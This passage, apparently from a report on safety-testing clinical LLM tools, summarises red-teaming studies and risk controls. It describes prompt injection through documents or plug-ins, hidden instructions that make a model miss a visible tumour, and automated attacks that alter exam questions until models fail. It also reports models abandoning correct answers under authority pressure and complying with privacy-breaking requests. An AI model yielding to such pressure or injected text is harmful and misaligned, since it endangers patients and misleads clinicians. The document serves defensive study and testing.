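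*Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes a larger test, EchoBench, in which a confident user urges a model to accept a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Specialist medical models such as LLaVA-Med did so in over 95% of trials, although some of these cases were general failures to follow instructions. Claiming to be a senior physician was the most effective form of pressure. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but this weakness is worth testing for in any clinical product because many of its users are senior physicians.

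The best-known deliberate attack is prompt injection, in which someone tries to get a bad answer by using text crafted to change the model's behaviour. According to *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, this text can come from the user or, without the user's knowledge, through a compromised component such as a plug-in or document search. The example tool would be exposed if it read outside letters or web pages, so its red team should include a security specialist as well as clinicians.

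Some attacks matter more for public chatbots than for a tool like this one. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* compared seven models, the best of which did well at diagnosis and at analysing medical records. All seven were vulnerable in a simulated misuse test that asked them to produce disinformation, but a clinician checking a care plan has little reason to ask for that.

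### One false detail

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to a false detail in an otherwise ordinary case. The researchers wrote 300 short cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease, and physicians checked them. Six models answered each case under three conditions, which gave 5,400 outputs. The researchers counted an output as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

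The models did so in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the settings. GPT-4o had the lowest rate under default settings, at 53%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. Warning the models that the input might be wrong reduced the failures, but many remained.

A newer model was not necessarily better. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) ran the test on GPT-5, which adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs. With a warning, it did so in far fewer.

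The 2026 follow-up used more realistic material. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that researchers gave nine models more than a million prompts. These were based on real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 physician-written cases. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary advice.

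*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* also varied the wording around the false claims. Most of the misleading arguments added to a claim made models less likely to accept it, but appeals to authority made them more likely to. This fits the EchoBench result. A red team for the example tool should therefore include notes in which a respected colleague has endorsed the mistake.

### Tests that continue until the model fails

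Human testers get tired, and their time is expensive. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, automated red-teaming with a system called DAS, for "dynamic, automatic and systematic". In its exam test, DAS gave each model questions from MedQA and sampled 100 that the model had answered correctly. Another LLM, the attacker, then altered each question, for example by adding an irrelevant story, hinting at a wrong answer or inserting an impossible measurement. The attacker kept trying different changes, for up to five rounds, until the model answered incorrectly.

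The models had a median score above 80% on the original questions. Under attack, they failed a median of 94% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Even the most resilient model, o4-mini, failed 69%. Pan and colleagues call this difference the "benchmarking gap".

Too few of the altered questions were flawed to explain most of the failures. Two physicians checked samples and judged 86% to 97% of the questions valid, depending on the type of change.

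The researchers also tested the six best models on 192 open-ended HealthBench cases. For each case, the attacker picked something the model had done correctly, such as sending a patient to the emergency department, and rewrote the prompt once to make the model get it wrong. This worked in 76% of cases on average. The result is in some ways more worrying than the 94%, because the attacker had only one try. But the attacker could see the scoring criteria and target one of them, unlike an ordinary user.

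Models failed many of the privacy tests without any attack. Pan and colleagues wrote 81 requests that would break privacy rules if a model carried them out, and the models complied with 86% on average. An explicit instruction to follow US and European privacy law reduced this to 67%. A simple checklist that included privacy would have exposed the problem.

To test for bias, DAS used 415 questions and changed the context but not the illness. Adding one sentence with a misleading cue, such as an authority's opinion or a memorable recent case, changed the recommendation 81% of the time. Changes to the patient's identity, language and emotional tone each did so about 24% of the time. These figures are for the variation the attacker considered most likely to work, so a random one would probably have had less effect.

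### How to read a failure rate

A failure rate depends on how many attempts the testers made. If a model fails on a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that fails on 40% of attempts has a 92% chance of failing at least once in five attempts. A model that fails on only 5% of attempts has the same chance of failing at least once in 50. Real attempts are not independent, particularly when an attacker learns from each answer, but the rate still can't be interpreted without the number of attempts.

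The choice of cases matters just as much. DAS tested for hallucination with 131 prompts from the Stanford workshop that had already made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate. The newer models hallucinated on about 74% of them. This shows that many old faults persist, but 74% is not the new models' general hallucination rate. Even an unchanged model would probably not have failed on every prompt again, because its answers vary.

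A different design can make similar models look far safer. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested eleven models on 690 medical scenarios, some with missing context or conflicting details. They scored each response from 0 to 1 on a rubric with seven dimensions. GPT-4o averaged 0.948, but in the DAS tests every model, including GPT-4o, went wrong on at least 69% of the exam questions it had first answered correctly. The rubric gave partial credit for responses to prepared scenarios, while DAS started from correct answers and kept testing until the model gave a wrong one.

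The models' average scores in the 690-scenario study ranged from 0.791 to 0.984, but their lowest scores are more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 had almost the same average (0.973 and 0.979), yet Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-5 never scored below 0.53.

GPT-5's result calls for some caution because GPT-5 also did the initial grading of every response, including its own. The researchers all work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company. People reviewed about 10% of the responses, including all the high-risk scenarios, and found that the automated judge overrated sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step. A maker that uses an LLM to grade red-team results should have clinicians check the answers that sound most caring as well as those that look wrong.

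Rates can also have different denominators. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of LLM-written clinical notes that found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 50% to 82% for planted details, because it counts sentences in ordinary notes, while the higher figures count cases that each contained a planted detail. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination.

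The answers a test allows also affect the rate. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about invented species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA" if they didn't know a species. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names. Permission to say "I don't know" may partly explain why GPT-5 did so much better here than with invented medical details, though classifying microbes is also a much narrower task than discussing a patient.

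Like an exam mark, a hallucination rate alone also counts all failures equally. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* that a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol would lead a clinician to take different actions.

These rates apply only when the triggering situation occurs, so the rate patients encounter also depends on how common that situation is. If the example tool builds on a false detail in 60% of the notes that contain one, and one note in 500 contains one, the tool would make this error in 0.12% of all notes. The red team can estimate the 60%, but the one in 500 has to come from real clinical records.

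### Which tests resemble real use?

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tried to make medical LLMs fail. This Taiwan-based team is separate from the Stanford workshop team. The reviewers asked whether a practising clinician could plausibly have written each test prompt in routine work. A plausible prompt could still contain wrong or incomplete information, since real clinical notes do.

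Only 11 of the 33 studies met this standard, and another three partly met it. Of the 19 that failed, 15 did so mainly because their prompts were designed to deceive the model, for example by asking it to explain why a wrong answer was right. Others replaced medical terms with artificial blanks or swapped the patient's sex for no clinical reason. Nineteen studies involved experts, but only eight of those were plausible. Nearly all the studies used isolated prompts, whereas a real diagnosis develops as new information arrives.

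The reviewers classed the 300-case study by Omar and colleagues as implausible because of its deceptive intent. Its lead author has argued that false details mislead chatbots "whether those errors are intentional or accidental", according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. That is a fair point, because a model receives only the text and not the writer's reasons. But clinicians seldom write down a disease that doesn't exist. They are more likely to copy a drug the patient stopped taking last month or paste in another patient's blood result. The study is therefore good evidence that models build on false premises, but weak evidence of how often they would do so in a clinic. The later test with altered discharge notes is closer to real use.

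An early version of the DAS study also failed the plausibility test. The published version added open-ended cases and physicians' checks, but some of its changes are still more realistic than others. A body temperature of 48°C could easily be a typing error, but a clinician would rarely ask which of several drugs is *not* the best treatment. This kind of reversal was the most effective single change in the exam test, with an average success rate of 60%.

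Chang, Hsieh and colleagues want researchers to use both kinds of test, and consider the current evidence insufficient for deployment decisions. The maker of the example tool could start by turning incident reports and near misses from clinics into test notes. It should report those results separately from the deliberate attacks, so a clinic can see which failures its own staff might cause in ordinary use.

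### What red-teaming cannot show

A red team can prove that a failure exists but not that none remain. Feier and colleagues wrote 1,500 scenarios and ran a random 690 of them, so the other 810 might have exposed further failures. If Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero on only one of the 690, a team that ran a random half of them would have had a 50% chance of missing that failure. Running all 1,500 would still test only what three clinicians thought of.

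The testers' backgrounds limit what they find. Everyone at the Stanford workshop wrote in English, at a single academic centre, and no clinical ethicists helped review the responses. Automated testing is also limited because, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, developers could train models to resist the particular changes DAS makes. A model that had learned to spot impossible temperatures might still miss an impossible dose.

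When a red team finds nothing, the product may be good or the team may be weak. Planting known faults can help show which. The maker could secretly disable the example tool's warnings for 20 drug pairs in a test copy and see how many the team discovers. If the testers find only 12, they have probably missed other faults of the same kind. This check would reveal little about kinds of failure nobody has thought of yet, since those are harder to plant.

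Most red-teaming exercises test the model alone, so they also don't show whether a clinician would have noticed a bad answer. In the safety case, the maker should state who did the testing, how many hours they spent, which version they tested and every severe failure they found. This report supports the sub-claim that the team has looked hard for hazards, but not the one that the tool catches most dangerous errors.

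## How does a red-team finding become a risk control?

A red-team report lists failures, and the maker has to decide what to do about each one. Suppose the red team finds that the example tool drops its warning about co-trimoxazole and warfarin when the note says that a cardiologist has approved the combination. The quickest response would be to add an instruction to the tool's prompt to ignore such approvals. That might correct the failure on this note, but the maker wouldn't know whether it worked on other notes or what else it had changed.

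A more reliable procedure has nine steps. With invented figures, it might go like this:

1. *Reproduce the failure.* The testers run the note 20 times with the cardiologist's approval and 20 times without it. The warning is missing from 14 runs with the approval and from one without.
2. *Name the hazard.* The hazard is a missing warning about a dangerous interaction. The model's deference to authority is a possible cause and belongs in a different column of the hazard log.
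3. *Rate severity and exposure.* A bleed on warfarin can kill. To estimate exposure, the clinic searches its old notes and finds a remark of this kind in one of every 40 that contain a dangerous interaction.
4. *Find the cause.* The testers change one thing at a time. When they give the model only the list of drugs, the warning returns in every run, so the model has the medical knowledge and the remark is what suppresses the warning.
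5. *Choose a control.* The maker moves the interaction check into a separate step that receives the drug list and none of the clinician's remarks.
6. *Retest.* The testers rerun the original notes, along with reworded ones that the engineers haven't seen. They need many runs, because a tool that still fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row.
7. *Check for new harms.* Some patients take a risky combination on purpose, with extra blood tests. The tool now warns about them at every visit, and their clinicians may start to dismiss its warnings.
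8. *Record the residual risk.* The new step can't catch an interaction if one of the drugs is missing from the list.
9. *Keep the case.* The notes join a regression suite, a set of tests that the maker reruns before each release.

The severity rating in step 3 depends on how many patients one fault can reach. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses a harm scale that classes the death of one patient as major and the deaths of several as catastrophic. At low likelihood, moving from major to catastrophic raises the risk rating in the NHS matrix from 3 to 4. The same fault in the example tool could affect patients in every clinic that uses it, so the maker has good reason to choose the higher severity grade.

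In step 9, Zhou recommends rerunning the suite after any change to the model, prompt or documents. The tests should check that the required facts are present and the forbidden advice is absent, without requiring identical wording. Zhou also recommends that organisations decide in advance which results block a release, because a team that sees a bad result the day before a launch will be tempted to explain it away.

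### Safer design comes first

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers should first try to control a risk by making the design itself safer. If that doesn't reduce the risk enough, they add protective measures, such as an automatic check or an alarm. Warnings to users and training come last because they work only if somebody remembers them at the right moment. For example, removing a product's ability to recommend insulin doses prevents it from recommending a wrong one, but a label saying "check all doses" may not protect a patient whose clinician is in a hurry.

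An instruction to an LLM is hard to place in this order. It is part of the product's design, but the model may not follow it, so it is closer to a written warning for staff than to a physical safeguard.

Narrowing the intended use is the most dependable control, because it removes the hazard together with the function. The maker of the example tool could stop it from commenting on insulin at all. Changing the manual would not be enough if the software still did so. Zhou suggests testing both the filter around the model and the whole product on a set of out-of-scope requests that should be refused or redirected. However, patients would also lose the warnings the tool would have got right.

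Fixed rules are the next choice wherever the correct answer can be written down. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, imagine a physician who asks an LLM about two common drugs before consulting the proper interaction database. The LLM may well be right, but it could miss a rare interaction or the patient's poor kidney function, and a reassuring answer might lead the physician to skip the database. A maker can avoid this by running the database check automatically on every plan. For doses, the LLM can find the patient's weight in the note while ordinary code calculates the dose and rejects any result above a set limit.

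A rule can fail for the same reason as the model it backs up. If the patient's record omits one of the two interacting drugs in 4% of dangerous plans, the LLM and the interaction table will both miss those plans, and no improvement to either can bring the combined miss rate below 4%.

Structured medical knowledge can also be used to filter a model's outputs. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a filter that compares outputs with a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts and the relations between them. It caught 91.9% of harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The second figure would probably be much lower in a clinic, where harmful responses should be rarer. Suppose half of the test responses were harmful. The filter must then have flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates in a clinic where only one response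 in 100 was harmful, about 96% of its flags would be false alarms.

### Retrieval helps when it finds the right page

Retrieval, where the model looks up vetted documents, is the control that researchers have studied most. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, Basu and Huynh (2026) reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025 and report that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30% to 50%, knowledge graphs by 25% to 45%, and specialised training by 15% to 25%. The studies used different tasks and definitions, and Basu and Huynh rated only 11 as high quality, so a maker can't assume that its own product will improve by the same amount. Retrieval-based tools also did best on NOHARM, but Wu and colleagues think these products have carefully tailored instructions as well, which makes it hard to tell how much retrieval contributed.

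Giving a model the wrong document can be worse than giving it none. In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 646 pairs of medical answers in which the false version differs from the true one by a small change, such as "without head injuries" instead of "with head injuries". A strong LLM judged whether answers were true. Its score, the average of the F1 for true answers and the F1 for false ones, was 91% with the right source passage and about 35% with a wrong one. That second score is below what it got with no passage, and close to the 33% it would get by giving every answer the same label. Some of the difficulty comes from the test itself, since reviewers confirmed only 86% of a sample of the false answers as real factual errors, but the questions were the same whichever passage the model had.

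The maker of the example tool should therefore test the search separately from the model. Fetching a drug's official labelling by its exact name is safer than searching for text that resembles the note, because that search might return the page for a similar drug. Someone also has to remove outdated documents when guidelines change.

### Checking what goes in

Many failures start with bad input. In Mount Sinai's account of the planted-detail study, the researchers call for tools that can "spot dubious input" and respond with caution. Ordinary code can do part of this. It can stop when it finds a body temperature of 48°C or a drug listed as both current and discontinued, and it can check diagnoses against a medical dictionary to find any that don't exist. But it can't recognise a plausible blood result that belongs to another patient.

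Basu and Huynh's review does not include input checks among its seven categories, and their benefit will depend on what is wrong with a clinic's records. They can also reject values that are unusual but true. The tool should therefore flag an unusual entry for the clinician to review instead of silently deleting it, because such an entry is sometimes the most important finding in the record.

Deliberate attacks need further controls. A review in *Nature* by Jan Clusmann and colleagues covers manipulated training data, hidden instructions and weak hospital computer systems. A hidden instruction could make a model overlook a tumour that is plainly visible in a tissue sample, according to *Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), a summary from EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden institute where Clusmann works. The reviewers recommend secure development, careful selection of training data,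 systematic evaluation and continuous monitoring. They also propose local AI oversight teams in hospitals and shared security centres to detect incidents across institutions. A centre that received reports of the same odd answer from 20 hospitals would investigate it, even if each hospital alone might have dismissed it as a fluke.

These are recommendations, not controls with a measured effect. A maker that rents its foundation model can't follow some of them because it can't inspect the training data, but it can still limit the damage by restricting what the tool can do. The example tool can't order tests or prescribe, so a hidden instruction in a referral letter could at worst produce a bad warning or suppress a good one. To test for leaks, Zhou suggests planting invented patient names and record numbers in the documents and then trying to get the system to reveal them.

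### What a warning prompt can do

A warning prompt tells the model that its input may contain errors and that it should not build on claims it can't confirm. It takes almost no effort to add. Omar and colleagues tested it on their 300 cases, each of which contained an invented detail. Across six models, the average failure rate fell from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, it fell from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature did not help, perhaps because the false detail changes the model's most probable answer, and a lower temperature only makes the model more likely to give that answer.

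The benefit of a warning prompt varied greatly between models. When Omar and colleagues later ran the test on GPT-5, the prompt reduced failures from 65% to 7.67%. GPT-5 failed more often than GPT-4o without the prompt but less often with it. A maker that compared the two models before writing the prompt could therefore have chosen the wrong one, and a maker that switches models has to measure the prompt's effect again.

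Every case in the 2025 study contained a false detail, so the results can't show how often the prompt made a model treat a true detail as doubtful. To measure this, the maker would need matching notes with rare but genuine findings. The improvement might not show in the hazard log, because "medium" likelihood covers 10% to 60% on the scale that Asgari and colleagues use.

### One full cycle, from error to retest

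Asgari and colleagues carried out the whole process on an LLM that writes notes from recorded consultations. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which develops such a product. They produced 25 notes in each of 18 experiments, mostly with GPT-4. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and looked for relevant statements that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

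The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They also sorted the hallucinations by type: invented facts, reversed facts (a "no" where the patient had said yes), unsupported causes, and mixed-up topics. Invented facts were the most common at 43%, followed by reversed facts at 30%. Senior staff then rated the major errors by likelihood and by harm.

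The notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a team that worked only on hallucinations would have left most of the major errors in place. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission (44% against 17%), but there were far more omissions.

The team then changed the instructions and repeated the test. In one early prompt, they told the model that every decision was "life or death". In a later version, they dropped that line, asked for a standard note format and all important negative findings, and told the model to write "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a condition's status. In another experiment, they had the model break the transcript into short facts and then write the note from those.

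| Errors in 25 notes | Early prompt | Revised prompt | Facts extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

Extracting the facts first made the notes much worse, even though it seems like a careful method, and the team dropped the idea before the safety assessment. Basu and Huynh report that a different step-by-step method reduced hallucinations by 38%, so the general idea can work, but the team could only have found out by retesting that this version did not.

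The drop in major hallucinations from four to one could be due to chance. If each error were equally likely to occur with either prompt, five errors would split at least this unevenly about 38% of the time. The drop in major omissions is stronger evidence of improvement. The team's method aims to change one setting at a time, but several instructions changed at once here, so it is unclear which of them helped.

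In a separate series, the model was instructed to fill in fixed fields for an electronic record. Changes to the instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to 0, and hallucinations went from 4 to 3. A team that keeps adjusting its prompts on the same few consultations may end up with prompts that suit only those, so the last retest before release should use new consultations.

### Declining to answer

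A system that detects when it can't answer reliably could flag this and leave the matter to a person. LLMs are not good at this on their own. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice questions with the correct answer removed and an option to reject the rest. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose that option about half the time when it read "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it read "I don't know", and 20% when it read "I need assistance". In the remaining cases it picked a wrong answer. Offering "I don't know" as an additional choice could even increase the number of wrong answers.

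Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, are more positive about giving models an option to abstain. In their tests, an explicit option consistently led to safer behaviour, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. The two teams agree that a bigger model won't solve the problem. They may disagree about the option partly because of how it was worded, which mattered a great deal in CLEAR, so a maker should test the exact words its product uses.

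Letting ordinary software make the decision is safer. Kwok and colleagues added a rule that withheld the checker's verdict when the retrieved passage did not closely match the question, which raised the score from 61% to 74% without retraining. The withheld cases go to a person, but this helps only if that person has better information. Expert clinicians working from retrieved passages scored 53% on the same benchmark.

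Declining poses a particular danger in the example tool because, when no warning appears, users can't tell whether the tool declined or found nothing wrong. If the medication list is missing, the screen should show that the interaction check did not run. The maker also has to count unnecessary refusals like SmartGuideline's.

### A second model as reviewer

A developer can have one model check another's work. Wu and colleagues tried this on NOHARM with three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one arrangement, a model revised its own advice. In another, a second model revised it. In the third, several models answered separately and one of them combined the answers.

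The gains from adding models depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and a careless combination could do worse than a good model alone. Review by a model from another company worked better than self-review, by 2.6 percentage points when the final reviewer and the number of models were the same. Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different companies make partly different mistakes. Their mistakes can still overlap heavily, as they did on the most dangerous radiology questions in the study by Wind and colleagues.

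Basu and Huynh put the reduction in hallucinations from self-review and similar methods at 20% to 35%. Every review adds cost and delay, and the tool has to finish before the patient leaves. A reviewer can also delete a correct warning. The maker could reduce that risk by letting the second model add warnings but not remove any that come from the interaction table.

Buyers of a ready-made hallucination detector should ask how the vendor tested it. In some older test sets, people wrote the true answers and an LLM wrote the false ones, so a detector could succeed by recognising the writing style. Kwok and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only surface features could tell the true answers from the false ones in such sets with 80% to 88% accuracy. Its accuracy was 31% to 56% on their own pairs, in which an LLM wrote both the true and the false answer.

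### What the clinician sees

Interface design affects whether clinicians act on a correct warning. The example tool could show a dangerous interaction separately from minor remarks and quote the words in the note that triggered it. A clinician who sees "penicillin allergy, from 2009 letter" next to a warning can recognise a false entry at once. The usual side effect is interruption, because warnings that block the screen get clinicians' attention at first but irritate them when repeated.

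Little has been measured. Five of the 44 studies in Basu and Huynh's review covered communication with users, but the review's table of effects has no figure for it. The largest reduction in the table, 85% to 95%, is for systems in which experts review the output. That is hard to reconcile with clinicians' score of 53% on MedFabric. Reviewers with time and good sources will catch far more than those without them.

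### How much risk is left?

How much a control helps patients depends on what else has to go wrong before a patient is harmed. Suppose clinicians use the example tool for 10,000 visits a month, and 0.5% of the records contain a false detail. The tool builds on such a detail 53% of the time without a warning prompt and 23% of the time with one, as GPT-4o did. Clinicians catch half of these failures, and 5% of the rest lead to severe harm. All these numbers except the two GPT-4o rates are invented.

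| Per month | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Records with a false detail | 50 | 50 |
| Tool builds on the detail | 26.5 | 11.5 |
| Clinician doesn't catch it | 13.25 | 5.75 |
| Severe events | 0.66 | 0.29 |

The prompt prevents 57% of the severe events, leaving between three and four a year. Because the calculation only multiplies its inputs, an error in any of them changes the result by the same proportion. If 0.1% of records contained a false detail instead of 0.5%, both final figures would be a fifth as large. A maker that has measured its failure rate to the nearest percentage point but guessed the exposure would do better to spend its next month reading real records.

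The table also assumes that clinicians catch half of whichever failures remain, which may be wrong. The 15 failures a month that the prompt removes may be the obvious ones, such as a disease that doesn't exist, and clinicians would have caught many of those anyway. In the worst case, the prompt removes all 13.25 failures that clinicians used to catch and only 1.75 of the others. The remaining 11.5 are all subtle, clinicians catch none of them, and 5% of them lead to severe events, which is 0.58 a month. The prompt then prevents 13% of severe events, although it still removes 15 failures a month.

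The prompt could instead remove the subtle failures first, in which case clinicians would catch everything that was left and this cause would lead to no severe events. Testing the prompt and clinicians separately can't distinguish these cases. The maker has to test clinicians on the notes where the tool still fails after the fix and count how many of those failures they notice.

### When to restrict or refuse

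If the remaining risk is above the manufacturer's criteria and further controls are impractical, ISO 14971 allows the manufacturer to weigh that risk against the medical benefit. At the invented rates used earlier, the example tool's 120,000 visits a year would include 60 plans with a dangerous interaction, and six of those would lead to a serious bleed if clinicians got no warning. If the tool catches nine in ten of these interactions and clinicians act on its warnings, it would prevent 5.4 bleeds a year.

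The tool prevents 5.4 bleeds a year, but false details lead to about 8 severe events a year without the prompt, 3.5 with it, and 6.9 with it if the safeguards fail together. If a severe event counts the same as a bleed, the tool does more good than harm only when the prompt is used and the safeguards don't fail together. This comparison somewhat understates the tool's net benefit, because some of those patients would have been harmed anyway when the clinician read the same false record, and because the tool also catches errors other than interactions. But a conventional interaction table that also caught nine in ten interactions would prevent the same 5.4 bleeds without an LLM, so the LLM is worth its risks only if it finds enough of the errors that the table can't.

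When the balance is unfavourable or unknown, the maker or the clinic can often restrict the tool instead of rejecting it. The maker could remove the function that fails, or sell only to clinics with reliable medication lists. A clinic could begin with a shadow deployment, in which the tool runs on live cases but the people giving care do not see its output.

A clinic should refuse a product with a severe failure if the only control left is reminding busy clinicians to be careful. It should also refuse if the fix works on the red team's notes but not on reworded ones, because the maker has then corrected its test cases without removing the cause. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the clinic should refuse the product unless it can retest the new version before anyone relies on it.

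Refusing a tool also carries risk. Moëll and Sand Aronsson argue that outright bans are impractical and lead people to use LLMs secretly, without oversight, and EKFZ for Digital Health notes that clinicians already use these systems informally, often without safeguards. A clinic that turns down the example tool may find its doctors pasting notes into a public chatbot, which nobody has tested for the task and which may expose patients' data. The clinic should still reject an unsafe tool, but it should offer its doctors a safer alternative, even if that is only an interaction table and a search of approved guidelines.

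## Does a clinician in the loop catch the errors?

The estimate of severe events for the example tool assumed that clinicians would catch half of its failures. Many safety arguments also rely on clinicians to catch failures, but without a figure for how many they will catch. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, and argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

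Review stops an error only if the clinician looks at the output, has time to check it, recognises the error and is willing to overrule the software. Suppose, as an invented example, that clinicians look at 90% of outputs, have time to check 60% of those, recognise 70% of the errors they check, and act on 80% of the errors they recognise. Review then stops 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 30%, of the errors, even though no single step looks bad. Review can also do harm if clinicians reject good advice.

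### Where review breaks down

Careful checking takes time that a clinic may not have. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would spend nearly two hours editing.

The reviewer may also not know the right answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). The researchers deliberately chose complex cases, but clinicians are most likely to want advice on such cases. Checking a recommendation can be easier than making the decision, for instance when a warning about warfarin links to the drug's labelling.

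A clinician who suspects that a recommendation is wrong may still follow it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average but accepted half of the wrong ones. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious when the specialist thinks it is a harmless cyst. The specialist has to justify skipping the biopsy in writing and may be liable if the tool is right.

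### What physicians did with good advice

Wu and colleagues tested how well physicians use an LLM's advice in the randomised part of the NOHARM study. The 101 participants were fully qualified US generalists, and each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two under each of these conditions:

- *Conventional resources*: internet search and medical references, without AI tools.
- *AI-assisted*: a chat window with GPT-5.4.
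- *Any resource*: anything the physician wanted, including chatbots and commercial clinical AI.

The study produced 606 plans, 202 per condition, and the researchers scored them with the rubrics and automatic grader they had used for the AI systems. Plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but leading models alone still scored better.

Many physicians made little or no use of the AI. Only 72 of the 101 exchanged any messages with the supplied assistant, and they sent an average of 1.8 per case. Those who sent more messages did not write better plans. The gap was larger when the researchers grouped plans by whether the physician had actually used the AI, but physicians chose whether to use it, so differences in skill or case difficulty could explain part of the gap.

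Wu and colleagues used the chat transcripts to estimate how much lower physicians scored because they left out good advice from the assistant. If the physicians had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the assistant's advice alone. The physicians had therefore thought of useful things that the assistant missed.

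Some of the omissions may matter less than the scores suggest, because the grader was strict and written answers have limits. The assistant's advice was mostly good, so the study shows little about how physicians respond to dangerous advice.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

To find out whether clinicians catch an LLM's errors, researchers have to plant some. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI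 Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top-choice diagnosis alone, the difference was 18.3 points. These figures are averages over all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the harm was confined to those three cases, their diagnostic reasoning scores fell by about 28 points.

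The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the 14 points may be the lost benefit of good advice.

An earlier experiment with mammograms found an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and not an LLM, but the result suggests that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it.

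Explanations do not reliably help clinicians catch an AI's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing clinicians visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the effect.

### Two failures with opposite remedies

The Pakistani physicians accepted bad advice, while the NOHARM physicians ignored good advice. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical would help with the first failure but make the second worse. A clinic has to know how often each failure happens to decide which remedy it needs.

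In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer exam-style questions. The physicians then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an LLM that looks up medical documents, and could change their answers. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). The rates are almost the same, but physicians lost more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, because CORA was right in most of these disagreements. If a warning label made physicians ten percentage points less likely to follow any advice that differed from their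 own answer, it would save about five correct answers and lose about 17.

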